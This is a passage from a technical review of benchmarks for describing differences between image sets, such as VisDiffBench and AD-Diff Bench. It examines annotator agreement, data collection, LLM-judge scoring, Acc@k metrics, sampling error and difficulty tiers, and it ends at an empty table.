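Dunlap and colleagues collected three human annotations for each of the 187 pairs. Each annotator looked at both sets and wrote down up to five differences before seeing the reference description and answering questions about it. The last column of the table was calculated for this report, for comparison.

| Question | Yes | Agreement between annotators | Agreement expected by chance |
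|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reference description a correct difference? | 96% | 93% | 92% |
| Is it the best description of the difference? | 93% | 87% | 87% |
| Does it match a difference you wrote? | 76% | 75% | 64% |

If each annotator says yes with probability p regardless of the pair, two annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.58 + 0.06 = 0.64 for p = 0.76. The comparison assumes that the published agreement is the share of annotator pairs who gave the same answer.

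On the first two questions, the annotators agreed about as often as chance predicts, which suggests that their few objections were scattered over the benchmark. If all three had rejected the same 4 per cent of pairs and accepted the rest, they would have agreed on every pair. The objections may therefore reflect slips or differences in taste more than a group of clearly faulty pairs. On the third question, the annotators agreed much more often than chance predicts, so they found some planted differences consistently easier to notice than others.

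The 96 per cent for correctness shows that the pictures seldom contradict the reference description, but it doesn't show that people can see the difference. An annotator who has just read that the glasses contain Merlot has little reason to object, even if the pictures don't show which wine it is. The 76 per cent is better evidence that people can see the difference, because the annotators wrote down their own differences before they saw the reference description.

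Dunlap and colleagues call the 76 per cent "indicative of human performance", but it is not directly comparable with Acc@1, which is the average score of a system's first answer. An annotator could write up to five differences and succeeded if any of them matched. For the yoga pair, an annotator who wrote "sunny weather" and then "people doing yoga" would succeed, but a system that returned the same two answers in the same order would get no credit under Acc@1.

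Most annotators wrote only one or two differences, so the figure is also not comparable with Acc@5, which counts the best of five answers. The annotators judged whether their own wording matched, and they could not give half credit. Human and system results are therefore hard to compare, but Dunlap and colleagues report that models did better than people on some pairs. One example is cities with Gothic architecture and cities with Modernist architecture, perhaps because someone who notices that the buildings look older may not know the name of the style.

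The researchers published the annotators' descriptions along with the original labels, so anyone who uses the benchmark can check whether a system's "wrong" answer describes something the annotators also noticed.

### Differences that VisDiffBench leaves out

The list of 150 sentence pairs lacks differences in position, size and image quality, partly because the images came from web searches and search engines handle some of these properties badly. Dunlap and colleagues found that a search for "a cat to the left of a dog" often returns pictures with the cat on the right. The closest pair to a difference in position is football players in defensive and offensive formations, and the closest to a difference in size is ankle boots and knee-high boots. No pair is about the number of objects, either.

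VisDiff's instructions to its proposer give "low quality" and "cars from a side view" as examples of good hypotheses. The system can return such answers, but they earn no credit on any pair in the benchmark.

Differences in image quality may still occur by accident. One hard pair consists of photographs of men in British army uniforms from the First and Second World Wars. The older photographs are probably grainier on average, so "grainy photographs" could be a true description of A, but a system that ranked it first would get no credit.

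### AD-Diff Bench

VisDiffBench contains few road scenes, so Truetsch and colleagues built a benchmark for them, AD-Diff Bench. They wrote the list of differences themselves and kept the type of object the same within each pair. A system therefore has to distinguish one group of pedestrians from another, for example, and never pedestrians from lorries. They collected the images in three ways:

| Part of the benchmark | Pairs | Images per set | How they chose set A | How they chose set B |
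|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-scraped | 180 | 100 | Top Bing results for a description | Top Bing results for another description |
| Annotation-filtered | 60 | 10 to 8,000 | Objects with a certain human label | Objects of the same class with a different label |
| CLIP-filtered | 80 | 100 | Objects that best match a keyword according to CLIP | Random objects of the same category |

The annotation-filtered and CLIP-filtered parts use pictures from KITTI, nuImages and the Waymo Open Dataset, all recorded by cameras on vehicles. One picture can contain a dozen pedestrians and as many cars. If one set has more people in red shirts, a caption of the whole street may leave the shirts out. Even if the captions mention them, a system would have to add up statements like "3 more people with red shirts" over thousands of pictures.

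Truetsch and colleagues avoid this by comparing object-centred patches, which are small images each cropped around one object. They make a patch as follows.

1. They locate the object with a bounding box, a rectangle drawn around it. The driving datasets already include these boxes, and a detection model can supply them for other data.
2. If the same object appears at several moments or in several cameras, they keep only one picture of it.
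3. They enlarge the box by 50 per cent and cut out that part of the picture.
4. They draw a red box around the object so that a model can tell which of several people or cars is meant.

Without the limit of one picture per object, a car waiting at a red light could fill a set with dozens of near-copies. The enlarged box preserves some context that a model may need. If the width and height both grow by half, the original box takes up about 44 per cent of the patch. The rest shows the surroundings, which can also reveal the answer. For example, a system might recognise parked cars by the row of other cars at the kerb.

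Patches make it easier to count objects with a property, but they remove most of the information about where each object was. A pedestrian in the middle of the road and one on the pavement are each centred in their own patch, and only the strip around them shows the difference. A benchmark built from patches is therefore poorly suited to testing differences in position, which VisDiffBench also lacks.

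### What each way of collecting guarantees

Some of the pictures a search engine returns for a query will be wrong, and the pictures may share other features that the query didn't mention. Dunlap and colleagues describe VisDiffBench's sets as having "perfect purity" when they introduce their experiments with swapped images, but they write in the supplement that the web pictures inevitably include noise. The annotators' check measures how often the reference description seemed right for a pair as a whole, not the share of wrong pictures in each set.

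However, searching the web can turn up almost anything people photograph and label, so the web-scraped part of AD-Diff Bench can include rare road users that seldom or never appear in the driving datasets. That part has ten pairs for each combination of three difficulty levels and six categories: pedestrians, cars and light trucks, micromobility (such as bicycles and e-scooters), large vehicles, traffic control devices, and a miscellaneous group.

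Truetsch and colleagues also inspected the web-scraped pairs by hand and removed those that didn't show the intended difference or that had another prominent one. In VisDiffBench, the one-difference rule applied to GPT-4's sentences, before anyone had seen the pictures. Applying it to the downloaded pictures protects better against unplanned differences, because two sentences can differ in one word while their search results differ in much more. The researchers can still miss less obvious differences. They report no check by independent annotators like the one for VisDiffBench, so the two benchmarks' error rates can't be compared.

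Human annotations give the cleanest sets because someone has labelled each object individually. A pair can then contain thousands of images without filling up with weak search results. But the planted difference has to be something the annotators of a driving dataset had a label for. If no dataset marks whether pedestrians carry umbrellas, this method can't produce a pair that differs in umbrellas, even if many of the images show them.

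A correctly labelled difference may also not be visible in the images. One annotation-filtered pair compares parked cars with stopped cars that still have the driver inside, a distinction Truetsch and colleagues describe as hard to recognise even for humans. An annotator may have used the rest of the scene to decide, but the system gets only the patch. If the patch is too dark or blurred to show whether a driver is inside, the system can't determine the correct label from that image.

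Every object has the right label, but the two sets may still differ in other ways because nothing else about them is controlled. For example, if construction workers appear mostly in Singapore and other pedestrians mostly in Boston, sorting pedestrians by occupation will also partly sort them by climate, clothing and street furniture.

The wide range of set sizes affects the ranker too. When a hypothesis has nothing to do with the difference between the sets, its AUROC should be 0.5, but chance moves it up or down. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this movement, is

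√((n_A + n_B + 1) / (12 × n_A × n_B))

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of images in the two sets. Suppose the ranker checks 30 irrelevant hypotheses and their errors are independent. The highest of them will typically be about two standard errors above 0.5:

| Images in each set | Standard error | Typical highest AUROC among 30 irrelevant hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
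| 8,000 | 0.005 | 0.51 |

With ten images per set, an irrelevant hypothesis can easily outrank a true one that has an AUROC of 0.75. With 8,000 images per set, this almost never happens, but the proposer still reads only 20 images from each set per round, so it may miss the difference if those images aren't representative.

CLIP filtering provides real driving images for properties that nobody had labelled. Truetsch and colleagues took keywords from the descriptions they had written for the web-scraped pairs. For each keyword, they used OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, to score all patches in the relevant category, and the 100 with the highest similarity became set A. They then looked through the results and discarded sets with too many wrong matches.

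In the other two parts of AD-Diff Bench, set B has a property of its own, such as being parked. In the CLIP-filtered part, B is 100 random patches from the same category as A, so the system has to state what makes A unusual among, for example, all pedestrians. A developer might ask a similar question about a suspicious group of images. If A's property is common, some images in B may also fit the keyword.

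The method guarantees that the images in A score highly for the keyword under a CLIP model. This may favour rankers of the same family, though this is an inference that Truetsch and colleagues do not report. If the ranker is the model that did the filtering and the hypothesis is the keyword itself, A contains the 100 highest-scoring patches in the category by construction. A patch in B can match their scores only if the random draw picked one of the same 100. The AUROC will therefore be 1 or very close to it, even if some of the patches don't show what the keyword names.

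Truetsch and colleagues use a different ranker, SigLIP 2, so the advantage should be smaller in their experiments. But SigLIP 2 was also trained to match images with text, and it may share some of OpenCLIP's strengths and mistakes. The two-stage version beats a single pass by more on the CLIP-filtered pairs (15 points for the first answer) than on the other two parts. Similarities between the two models could explain this, but so could stray images in the sets, whose effect a ranker averages out. Repeating the comparison with a ranker that answers yes or no about each image could help separate these explanations.

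Discarding bad sets by hand fixes some of CLIP's mistakes, but it also narrows the range of differences. If CLIP can't recognise a property, its top 100 will contain many wrong matches and the researchers will drop the set, so only properties that CLIP recognises well remain. This fits Truetsch and colleagues' observation that the CLIP-filtered differences mostly have a large effect on an object's appearance, while many of the annotation-filtered ones are hard to see.

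Later work can depend less on any one of these methods by testing on several collections. *CCDiff*, by Bisht, Li and colleagues, uses VisDiffBench together with MetaShift, an older collection of image sets with labelled differences, and MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays. Its system finds differences by comparing candidate concepts statistically, with no language model in the main step. MetaShift adds variety, but its labels may not be cleaner, since Dunlap and colleagues found a significant amount of noise in it.

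Some parts of AD-Diff Bench are harder than others to test again on the same images. KIT-MRT's *AD-Diff*, the benchmark's code repository, includes the KITTI and nuImages patches, but users have to extract the Waymo patches because of that dataset's licence. For the web-scraped part, it provides only the images' addresses, because German copyright law doesn't allow the researchers to distribute the pictures. Some addresses will stop working over time, so the researchers recommend running the searches again. A new search will return different pictures, which the researchers haven't checked manually as they did the original pairs.

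## Scoring an answer: the judge and the top-k rule

One of the hard pairs in VisDiffBench compares "Cyclists in a time-trial race" (set A) with "Cyclists in a mountain stage race" (set B). VisDiff's top hypothesis was "Cyclists participating in a time trial". This has the same meaning as the reference description but different wording, so Dunlap and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 as a judge to compare the two. The judge gave the hypothesis a 1, the highest score. There are 50 hard pairs, so this score adds 1/50 = 0.02 to VisDiff's Acc@1 on them.

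### The judge

The judge receives three short texts: the description of A, the description of B and the hypothesis. It replies with 2, 1 or 0, and halving the reply gives the score:

- 1 if the hypothesis means the same as the description of A
- 0.5 if it is more often true of A than of B, but broader or narrower than the best answer
- 0 otherwise

The instructions include an example in which A shows dogs in the snow and B shows dogs next to cats. "Dogs in winter time" gets full credit. "Animals in the snow" is too broad and "golden retrievers on a ski slope" is too narrow, so each gets half credit. AD-Diff Bench uses the same three scores. SynD5's judge only decides whether an answer is equivalent to the reference.

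The judge does not receive the images. It therefore gives 0 to an accurate description of a difference that nobody planted, and it can give credit for a planted difference that the sets no longer contain.

Dunlap and colleagues published some of the judge's decisions on VisDiff's top hypotheses:

| Set A | Set B | Hypothesis | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins in the snow | Seals in the snow | penguins standing together | 1 |
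| Green apples in a basket | Red apples in a basket | Green apples | 0.5 |
| Motorcycles on a street | Bicycles on a street | futuristic motorcycle design | 0.5 |
| Shiny metallic cars | Matte finish cars | cars with reflective backgrounds | 0.5 |
| Cupcakes topped with buttercream | Cupcakes topped with fondant | Cupcakes with coffee frosting | 0.5 |
| Bonsai trees in cascade style | Bonsai trees in informal upright style | Repetition of "bonsai" in the caption | 0 |

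They count the score for "Green apples" as an error. Both sets show apples in baskets, so colour is the only difference and the answer deserved a 1. The judge was more lenient with the penguin hypothesis, which also leaves out the setting and adds a detail that the reference lacks. The half point for "cars with reflective backgrounds" looks generous too, because the phrase describes what is behind the cars, not their paint. Correcting the apple score would raise the score on the 50 medium pairs by only 0.01, so a single error like this matters little, though a consistent tendency to be strict or lenient would matter more.

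To check the judge, Dunlap and colleagues had four people score 200 hypotheses and compared their average with several automatic scores. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the human average, and GPT-3.5's had 0.62. BLEU-4, a standard measure that counts the runs of up to four words that two texts share, had 0.14. Two descriptions of three or four words each can mean the same thing without sharing any words. BERTScore, which Zhong, Snell and colleagues had tried on the D3 tasks, had 0.27.

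A high correlation means that the judge tends to give higher scores where people do, but it doesn't show that the scores are at the right level. A judge that always gave half the human score would have a correlation of 1, but it would halve every system's measured accuracy. The correlation of 0.80 is therefore better evidence for comparisons between systems than for any single accuracy figure.

Truetsch and colleagues measured agreement more directly. Their judge, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, gave the same score as a human annotator for 80.3 per cent of more than 1,000 hypotheses, with an average error of 0.104. If every disagreement had been by half a point, the average error would have been 0.197 × 0.5 = 0.099. The actual figure is slightly higher because the judge and the annotator were a full point apart on about 1 per cent of the hypotheses. However, the rate of exact agreement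 depends on the mix of answers. If 80 per cent of the hypotheses were plain misses, a judge that always answered 0 would match the annotator about as often. The hypotheses came from VisDiffBench, so the check doesn't show how well the judge handles descriptions of traffic.

A judge may be less reliable in a specialist field. In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system and a benchmark of 57 pairs for comparing sets of chest X-rays. Their judge is GPT-4.1-nano, a small model. They support its use with earlier agreement studies, including the one on VisDiffBench, but agreement on subjects such as apples and penguins may not carry over to radiology. Their judge's instructions give full credit to "Left lung consolidation" for the reference "Left-sided opacity", although consolidation is only one kind of opacity and a narrower answer would normally get half credit.

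### From judge scores to Acc@k

A system returns a ranked list for each pair, and Acc@k keeps only the best score among the first k hypotheses:

Acc@k = (1/n) × Σᵢ max(sᵢ₁, sᵢ₂, …, sᵢₖ)

where n is the number of pairs and sᵢⱼ is the judge's score for the hypothesis at rank j for pair i. Here are three invented pairs with five ranked hypotheses each:

| Rank | A: red umbrellas, B: black umbrellas | A: breakfast tables, B: dinner tables | A: trams, B: buses |
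|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red umbrellas (1) | wooden tables (0) | rail vehicles (0.5) |
| 2 | rainy streets (0) | bowls of cereal (0.5) | vehicles on rails (0.5) |
| 3 | crowds of people (0) | white tablecloths (0) | vehicles running on tracks (0.5) |
| 4 | a city at night (0) | tables set for breakfast (1) | transport on rails (0.5) |
| 5 | people with umbrellas (0) | glasses of orange juice (0.5) | city rail vehicles (0.5) |

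For Acc@1, only the first row counts:

Acc@1 = (1 + 0 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.50

For Acc@5, each pair contributes the best score in its column:

Acc@5 = (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.83

The breakfast pair adds nothing to Acc@1 but a full point to Acc@5, because one hit anywhere in the first five is enough. The four wrong hypotheses about umbrellas do not lower Acc@5, whether each one is false or describes a real difference between the two sets. A person using the system on a real problem would have to check all five hypotheses, with no judge to point out the right one.

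A similar problem arises when a benchmark scores image captions only by whether they mention certain objects. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) notes that this scoring favours verbose models, since longer captions cover more of the objects. Acc@k limits this by counting only a fixed number of hypotheses, but within that limit, including a doubtful guess doesn't lower a system's score.

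A system is also more likely to match the reference if its guesses differ from each other. If each of five hypotheses has a 30 per cent chance of matching and they are independent, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. If they are five wordings of one idea, like the tram hypotheses, the chance stays close to 30 per cent. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, the reference was a normal heart size, and the third and fourth hypotheses in the first round were both about normal heart size and normal contours of the central chest, so the fourth could hardly improve the system's Acc@5.

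This preference for variety suits users, who gain little from reading the same finding twice, but it also allows hedging. A system that detects that the apples differ in colour but mixes up the two sets could list both "green apples" and "red apples". It would get full credit for the correct answer even though the other is the opposite of the truth.

Taking the best of several scores also makes the judge's lenient mistakes matter more. If the judge wrongly gives credit to 5 per cent of bad hypotheses and its mistakes are independent, a list of five bad hypotheses has about a 23 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of getting undeserved credit. Strict mistakes matter less, because another good hypothesis in the list can still earn the credit if the judge marks one down. Acc@5 is therefore more likely than Acc@1 to be too high.

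### What the gap between Acc@1 and Acc@5 says about the ranker

If a ranker always put the best of its first five hypotheses on top, Acc@1 and Acc@5 would be equal. The gap between them is the credit a system loses by ordering those five imperfectly. On the hard pairs, VisDiff has an Acc@1 of 0.61 and an Acc@5 of 0.80, so reordering its first five hypotheses could raise its Acc@1 by up to 0.19.

A small gap doesn't necessarily mean the ranker is good. VisDiff's gap was 0.14 without its ranker (0.54 against 0.68), and the ranker widened it by moving good hypotheses into the top five from further down the list.

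To see how many good hypotheses remain further down, evaluators can apply the same rule to the whole list. Shen and colleagues report this as Acc@N. In one step of their experiments, they replaced only the ranker, exchanging a general CLIP model for CheXzero, a similar model trained on chest X-rays:

| Ranker | Acc@1 | Acc@5 | Whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| General CLIP model | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
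| CheXzero | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The whole-list score stayed the same because the proposer had not changed. The proposer generated good hypotheses for most pairs, but the general ranker seldom put them near the top.

The final version of RadDiff scored 0.47 for the first answer, 0.68 for the top five and 0.90 for the whole list. Its first answer lost about 0.20 of the possible credit because the best hypothesis was at ranks two to five, 0.23 because it was further down, and 0.10 because the proposer had not written a fully matching hypothesis. A better ranker could therefore raise the first-answer score much more than a better proposer could. Acc@1 and Acc@5 alone would show the last two losses as a single loss of 0.32.

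The gap can also arise when the ranker works correctly. If "grainy photographs" separates the two sets of army uniforms better than the planted difference does, the ranker should put it first, but doing so still lowers the Acc@1 score.

### Pooling the subsets

Dunlap and colleagues define Acc@k as an average over all 187 pairs, but they report results separately for each subset of VisDiffBench. Weighting VisDiff's subset scores by the number of pairs gives the overall figures:

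Acc@1 = (37 × 0.78 + 50 × 0.88 + 50 × 0.75 + 50 × 0.61) / 187 = 0.75

Acc@5 = (37 × 0.96 + 50 × 0.99 + 50 × 0.86 + 50 × 0.80) / 187 = 0.90

The 37 pairs are those from ImageNet-R and ImageNet*, and the groups of 50 are the easy, medium and hard web pairs. The overall Acc@1 of 0.75 depends on this mixture, so the same system would score lower if the benchmark had a larger share of hard pairs.

Pooling can also change which system ranks first. Dunlap and colleagues tested a version in which GPT-4V, a model that accepts images, was given the sampled pictures directly in one large grid. Its pooled Acc@1 is 0.78, higher than the 0.75 of the caption-based version that they adopted as VisDiff. At Acc@5, VisDiff scores higher, with 0.90 against 0.88 for the grid version. They chose the caption-based version because it did best on the hard pairs and cost less to run, but someone who had only the pooled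 Acc@1 might have chosen the grid version.

In AD-Diff Bench, 180 of the 320 pairs come from web searches. A pooled score would mostly reflect those pairs, although the benchmark's other two parts are closer to what a self-driving car records.

### Sampling error

A different set of 50 hard pairs would probably have given VisDiff a somewhat different score. We can estimate by how much. The standard error of an average over n pairs is the standard deviation of the pair scores divided by √n. For scores between 0 and 1 with an average of p, the standard deviation is at most √(p(1 − p)), which it reaches when every score is either 0 or 1. For a score of 0.61 on 50 pairs, the 95 per cent margin is therefore at most

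1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39 / 50) = 0.135

or about 13.5 percentage points either way. Half credits make it smaller. For example, if 24 pairs scored 1, 13 scored 0.5 and 13 scored 0, the average would also be 0.61, but the margin would be 11.5 points.

The grid version with GPT-4V scored 0.57 on the same hard pairs, and VisDiff scored 0.61. If the two scores came from separate samples of pairs, the margin of error for their difference could be as large as 19 points, so a 4-point gap would be weak evidence of a real difference. Reducing the margin to 4 points would take about 1,160 pairs for each system.

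Since both systems answered the same 50 pairs, a paired test is more sensitive. It compares the two systems' scores on each pair, so pairs that are easy or hard for both systems no longer add noise. A simple version is the sign test, which counts how often each system did better and ignores ties.

Here, even the sign test can't establish a difference. A gap of 0.04 over 50 pairs is two points in total. The most one-sided result with that total is for VisDiff to win four pairs by half a point each and tie on the other 46. If the systems were equally good, four untied pairs would all favour the same system with probability 2 × (½)⁴ = 0.125, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. If VisDiff had also lost some pairs, the evidence would be weaker. A paired t-test would give a p-value of about 0.04 in this extreme case, but it is unreliable when only four differences are not zero.

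A system's score also changes from run to run, because the proposer draws new samples of images each time. In their experiments with swapped images, Dunlap and colleagues report 63 per cent for VisDiff on the intact hard pairs, compared with 61 per cent in their main results. That difference is half the gap between VisDiff and the grid version. Truetsch and colleagues average their results over three runs, which reduces this source of error but not the error from the choice of pairs, since every run uses the same pairs.

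The margin is smaller for larger benchmarks. For the pooled Acc@1 of 0.75 over 187 pairs, it is about 6 percentage points. This assumes that the pairs are independent, but several of VisDiffBench's pairs test the same ability, such as telling materials apart, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. RadDiff's benchmark has only 13 hard pairs, so one more hit raises the score on them by almost 8 percentage points. The system's score of 0.23 is a total of 3 out of a possible 13.

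### Other ways to score

Averaging the judge's scores over the whole list, a graded form of precision, would make wrong hypotheses lower the score. In the invented example, the umbrella list would get 0.2, the breakfast list 0.4 and the tram list 0.5. The tram list would score highest, although it never names trams, because it repeats one half-right idea five times. Removing duplicates before scoring would fix this. A harder problem is that averaging counts true but unplanned differences as mistakes, so a system that reported more of the real differences between the sets could score lower.

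Benchmarks for pairs of single images have a partial solution. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DiffCap-Bench*, give the judge a list of all the differences that human experts confirmed, 6.25 per image pair on average. The judge counts how many of them a model describes correctly (c), how many it mentions but gets wrong (w), and how many differences it invents (h). With L differences on the list, the scores are

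recall = c / L

precision = c / (c + w + h)

hallucination rate = h / L

They also compute F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Suppose the list has six differences, and a model describes four correctly, gets one wrong and invents three. Its recall is 4/6 = 0.67, its precision is 4/8 = 0.50, its F1 is 0.57 and its hallucination rate is 3/6 = 0.50. Under a rule like Acc@k, the same answer could get full marks for a single correct difference.

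Wei and colleagues do not penalise valid details that are missing from the list, or differences that the experts couldn't settle. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a similar rule for captions of single images. When a caption makes a claim that the human reference lacks, a judge checks the claim against the image and labels it verified, false or ambiguous. The caption is not penalised for extra details that the image supports.

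Paired-set benchmarks could adopt the same principle by measuring the validity of each hypothesis that doesn't match the reference. A hypothesis that holds for the full sets would count as neutral, and one that doesn't would lower the score. "Grainy photographs" would then no longer score the same as a false guess. This would take many more judgements, though. VisDiffBench's sets contain about 67,000 images, so checking five hypotheses per pair on every image would take about 335,000 yes/no decisions. CLIP could make these decisions with little compute, but VisDiff already uses CLIP to discard hypotheses that don't separate the sets. Checking with CLIP again would therefore pass nearly everything VisDiff returned, including hypotheses that CLIP had wrongly kept.

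Multiple choice removes the need for a judge. Each of the 1,756 questions in *VDiff-Bench* shows two images and offers four statements: a real difference, two plausible but false ones, and "no difference". The chosen letter is scored against the answer key. *VDiff-Bench* prefers this to *DiffCap-Bench*'s approach because earlier research has found language-model judges to be biased and easy to mislead. The large number of questions also narrows the confidence intervals. The best model scored 89.6 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 87.9 to 91.2 that allows for several questions sharing one image pair.

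But the answer options can contain clues to the correct answer. Random guessing gets 25 per cent. "No difference" is never correct, so guessing among the other three gets 33.3 per cent. A baseline that used only the capitalisation and punctuation of the options, without the images, reached 38.2 per cent. On questions about objects that appear or disappear, it reached 61.2 per cent, almost the same as GPT-5.4 with the images (61.7).

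Multiple choice would also remove much of the difficulty from set difference captioning. If "people practising yoga" were already among the options, a system could calculate an AUROC for each option and choose the highest without generating that description itself. This would test the ranker but not the proposer.

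## Difficulty tiers and what systems score on them

Dunlap and colleagues divide the 150 web pairs of VisDiffBench into three tiers of 50. An easy pair contrasts two general classes, such as dogs and cats playing in a park. A medium pair contrasts two narrower classes of the same kind of thing, such as SUVs and sedans on a road. A hard pair has a subtle difference, such as practising yoga versus meditating in the mountains.

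These definitions come from the prompt the researchers used to have GPT-4 write the sentences. The prompt says that the easy level should compare a "super class" and the medium level a "fine-grained class", but it defines the difficult level only as "difficult, non-trivial differences" and gives two examples. Someone else could apply the first two rules to a new pair, but the third is a matter of judgement. One example, sunrise and sunset over Santorini, is in the hard tier. The other, a sitting Bengal cat and a sitting Siamese cat, ended up in the medium tier after the researchers adjusted GPT-4's labels by hand. This is consistent with the placement of golden retrievers and Labradors, which are also in the medium tier.

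Other pairs fit their tier less well. Most people can tell a fedora from a baseball cap at a glance, but that pair is in the hard tier. Gothic cathedrals and Baroque churches are rated medium, while cities with Gothic and Modernist architecture are rated hard, even though a Baroque church looks more like a Gothic one than a concrete tower does. The researchers assigned the tiers before they downloaded any pictures, so a tier reflects how hard a pair seems from its sentences, and the pictures may be easier or harder to tell apart.

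### The original scores

Dunlap and colleagues tested six combinations of a proposer and a ranker in 2023. Each cell gives Acc@1, then Acc@5. The first row is VisDiff.

| Proposer | Ranker | Hard | Medium | Easy | ImageNet-R and ImageNet* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 reading BLIP-2 captions | CLIP | 0.61, 0.80 | 0.75, 0.86 | 0.88, 0.99 | 0.78, 0.96 |
| GPT-4V looking at a grid of pictures | CLIP | 0.57, 0.74 | 0.75, 0.87 | 0.95, 1.00 | 0.86, 0.92 |
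| LLaVA-1.5 looking at a grid of pictures | CLIP | 0.28, 0.43 | 0.39, 0.49 | 0.71, 0.81 | 0.27, 0.39 |
| BLIP-2 with subtracted embeddings | CLIP | 0.12, 0.23 | 0.13, 0.33 | 0.48, 0.69 | 0.68, 0.85 |
| GPT-4 reading BLIP-2 captions | LLaVA-1.5, yes or no about each picture | 0.38, 0.62 | 0.58, 0.80 | 0.78, 0.99 | 0.78, 0.88 |
| GPT-4 reading BLIP-2 captions | Vicuna-1.5, yes or no about each caption | 0.31, 0.61 | 0.49, 0.77 | 0.60, 0.92 | 0.42, 0.70 |

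LLaVA-1.5 is an open model that accepts images, and Vicuna-1.5 is an open language model.

Every combination scores lower on the medium tier than on the easy tier, and lower still on the hard tier. Since the systems work in quite different ways, this is good evidence that the tiers are in the right order. The size of each drop depends on the system. VisDiff's first answers lose 13 points between easy and medium and another 14 between medium and hard, while the embedding version loses 35 points and then only 1.

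Dunlap and colleagues' table doesn't support their claim that the caption-based proposer beats the others by a large margin on every part of the benchmark. GPT-4V's first answers are better on the easy tier and the ImageNet pairs, level on the medium tier, and 4 points worse on the hard tier. The caption-based proposer's large margins are over LLaVA-1.5 and, outside the ImageNet pairs, over the embedding version. LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4V received the same kind of grid, but GPT-4V scored twice as high on the hard tier, so LLaVA-1.5 accounts for much of the apparent weakness of grids.

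Grids reduce the detail in each picture. With 40 pictures in four rows of ten, each gets a fortieth of the space, which is enough to tell a dog from a cat but perhaps not a Rolex from an Omega. The researchers attribute the drop on the hard tier to this loss of detail.

More detailed captions lowered accuracy on subtle differences. LLaVA-1.5 writes captions of about 391 characters, nearly ten times as long as BLIP-2's. When GPT-4 used these longer captions, Acc@1 on the hard tier fell from 0.61 to 0.51, while the easy and medium scores changed by only a point or two. Accuracy on hard pairs also fell when GPT-4 received more than 20 captions from each set. In both cases, the extra text probably consists mostly of details unrelated to the difference.

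Replacing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 lowered Acc@1 by 7 points on the easy tier, 8 on the medium tier and only 1 on the hard tier. If the hard pairs demand strong reasoning or world knowledge, as the researchers say, Acc@1 should have dropped most on the hard tier. The captions more likely limit scores there, because they can leave out the difference, as they did with the cupcake toppings. With 50 pairs in each tier, though, gaps this small could also be due to chance.

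### Rankers on the hard tier

Three of the six combinations share a proposer and differ only in the ranker. On the hard tier, their Acc@1 is 0.61 with CLIP, 0.38 with LLaVA-1.5 and 0.31 with Vicuna-1.5, compared with 0.54 without a ranker. The two yes/no rankers, LLaVA-1.5 and Vicuna-1.5, therefore lowered accuracy, even though they checked the hypotheses on far more pictures than the proposer had seen. They also lowered Acc@5, from 0.68 without a ranker to 0.62 and 0.61.

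Dunlap and colleagues attribute CLIP's advantage to its graded scores. For the hypothesis "men wearing Rolex watches", a model that can't reliably tell watch brands apart may answer yes for any picture with a wristwatch. It then answers yes equally often for both sets, so the measured validity is 0 and the correct hypothesis falls to the bottom of the list. CLIP may not reliably identify the brand in each picture either, but if its similarity scores are slightly higher on average for the Rolex pictures, the AUROC rises above 0.5. The scores fit this explanation. CLIP's lead over LLaVA-1.5 grows from 10 points on the easy tier to 17 on the medium tier and 23 on the hard tier, while on the ImageNet pairs, where the style is usually obvious, both score 0.78.

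The formula that turns CLIP's scores into a ranking matters less. On the hard tier, sorting by the difference in average similarity gives an Acc@1 of 0.60, and sorting by the p-value of that difference gives 0.58. Using either formula instead of AUROC lowers the score by at most 6 points on any part of the benchmark.

These results don't show that yes/no checks are bad in general, because current models answer questions about pictures much better than LLaVA-1.5 did. Truetsch and colleagues chose a CLIP-type ranker partly because of the 2023 comparison and did not test a yes/no ranker.

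### Why subtraction works for style

The embedding proposer compares embeddings instead of captions or the pictures themselves. BLIP-2 turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the picture shows. The system averages the embeddings of 20 pictures from A, subtracts the average embedding of 20 pictures from B, and passes the result to BLIP-2's language model as if it came from a picture.

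Suppose that embeddings add up neatly, so that each average is the sum of what the two sets share and what is special about one of them:

average of A = shared content + property of A

average of B = shared content + property of B

average of A − average of B = property of A − property of B

If A contains clip art and B contains ordinary pictures of the same objects, B has no special property of its own. Subtracting B from A therefore leaves "clip art", which a language model can name. Most pairs from ImageNet-R and ImageNet* have this form, and the method's Acc@1 on them is 0.68. In the web pairs, each side usually has its own property. As Dunlap and colleagues point out, "cat" minus "dog" is not a meaningful concept, and neither is "yoga" minus "meditation".

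This can't be the whole explanation, because the easy tier also swaps one class for another, and the method still scores 0.48 there. The overlap between the two sets probably matters too. Snow-covered mountains and desert dunes share little, so much of what makes the mountains recognisable remains after the subtraction. People doing yoga and people meditating share mats, clothes, mountains and sometimes poses, so little remains once those cancel out.

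What is left must also stand out from the noise of a small sample. If one number in the embedding varies between pictures with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages of 20 pictures has a standard deviation of

σ × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 0.32σ

If a property shifts the average of any single measurement by less than about a third of the ordinary variation between pictures, that shift is smaller than the typical sampling error.

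Results on AD-Diff Bench support the explanation about one-sided properties. In the benchmark's CLIP-filtered part, only set A has a planted property and set B is a random sample, so subtraction should work best there. The embedding proposer of Truetsch and colleagues gets its highest Acc@1 on this part, 0.41 against 0.33 on the web pairs, whereas the other proposers do better on the web pairs. Even so, 0.41 is more than 20 points below the other proposers.

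### Later scores on the same pairs

Riccio and colleagues kept VisDiff's proposer and ranker but replaced the captions with summaries of whole sets. For each set, a model answers a question about ten random pictures, and the system turns the answers into a statement such as "the desert is golden yellow" and more general versions such as "the desert has a warm colour". A CLIP model checks these statements on the full set, and the system keeps the most specific one that holds for at least 80 per cent of the pictures. The proposer then receives the collected statements about A and B.

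| System | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
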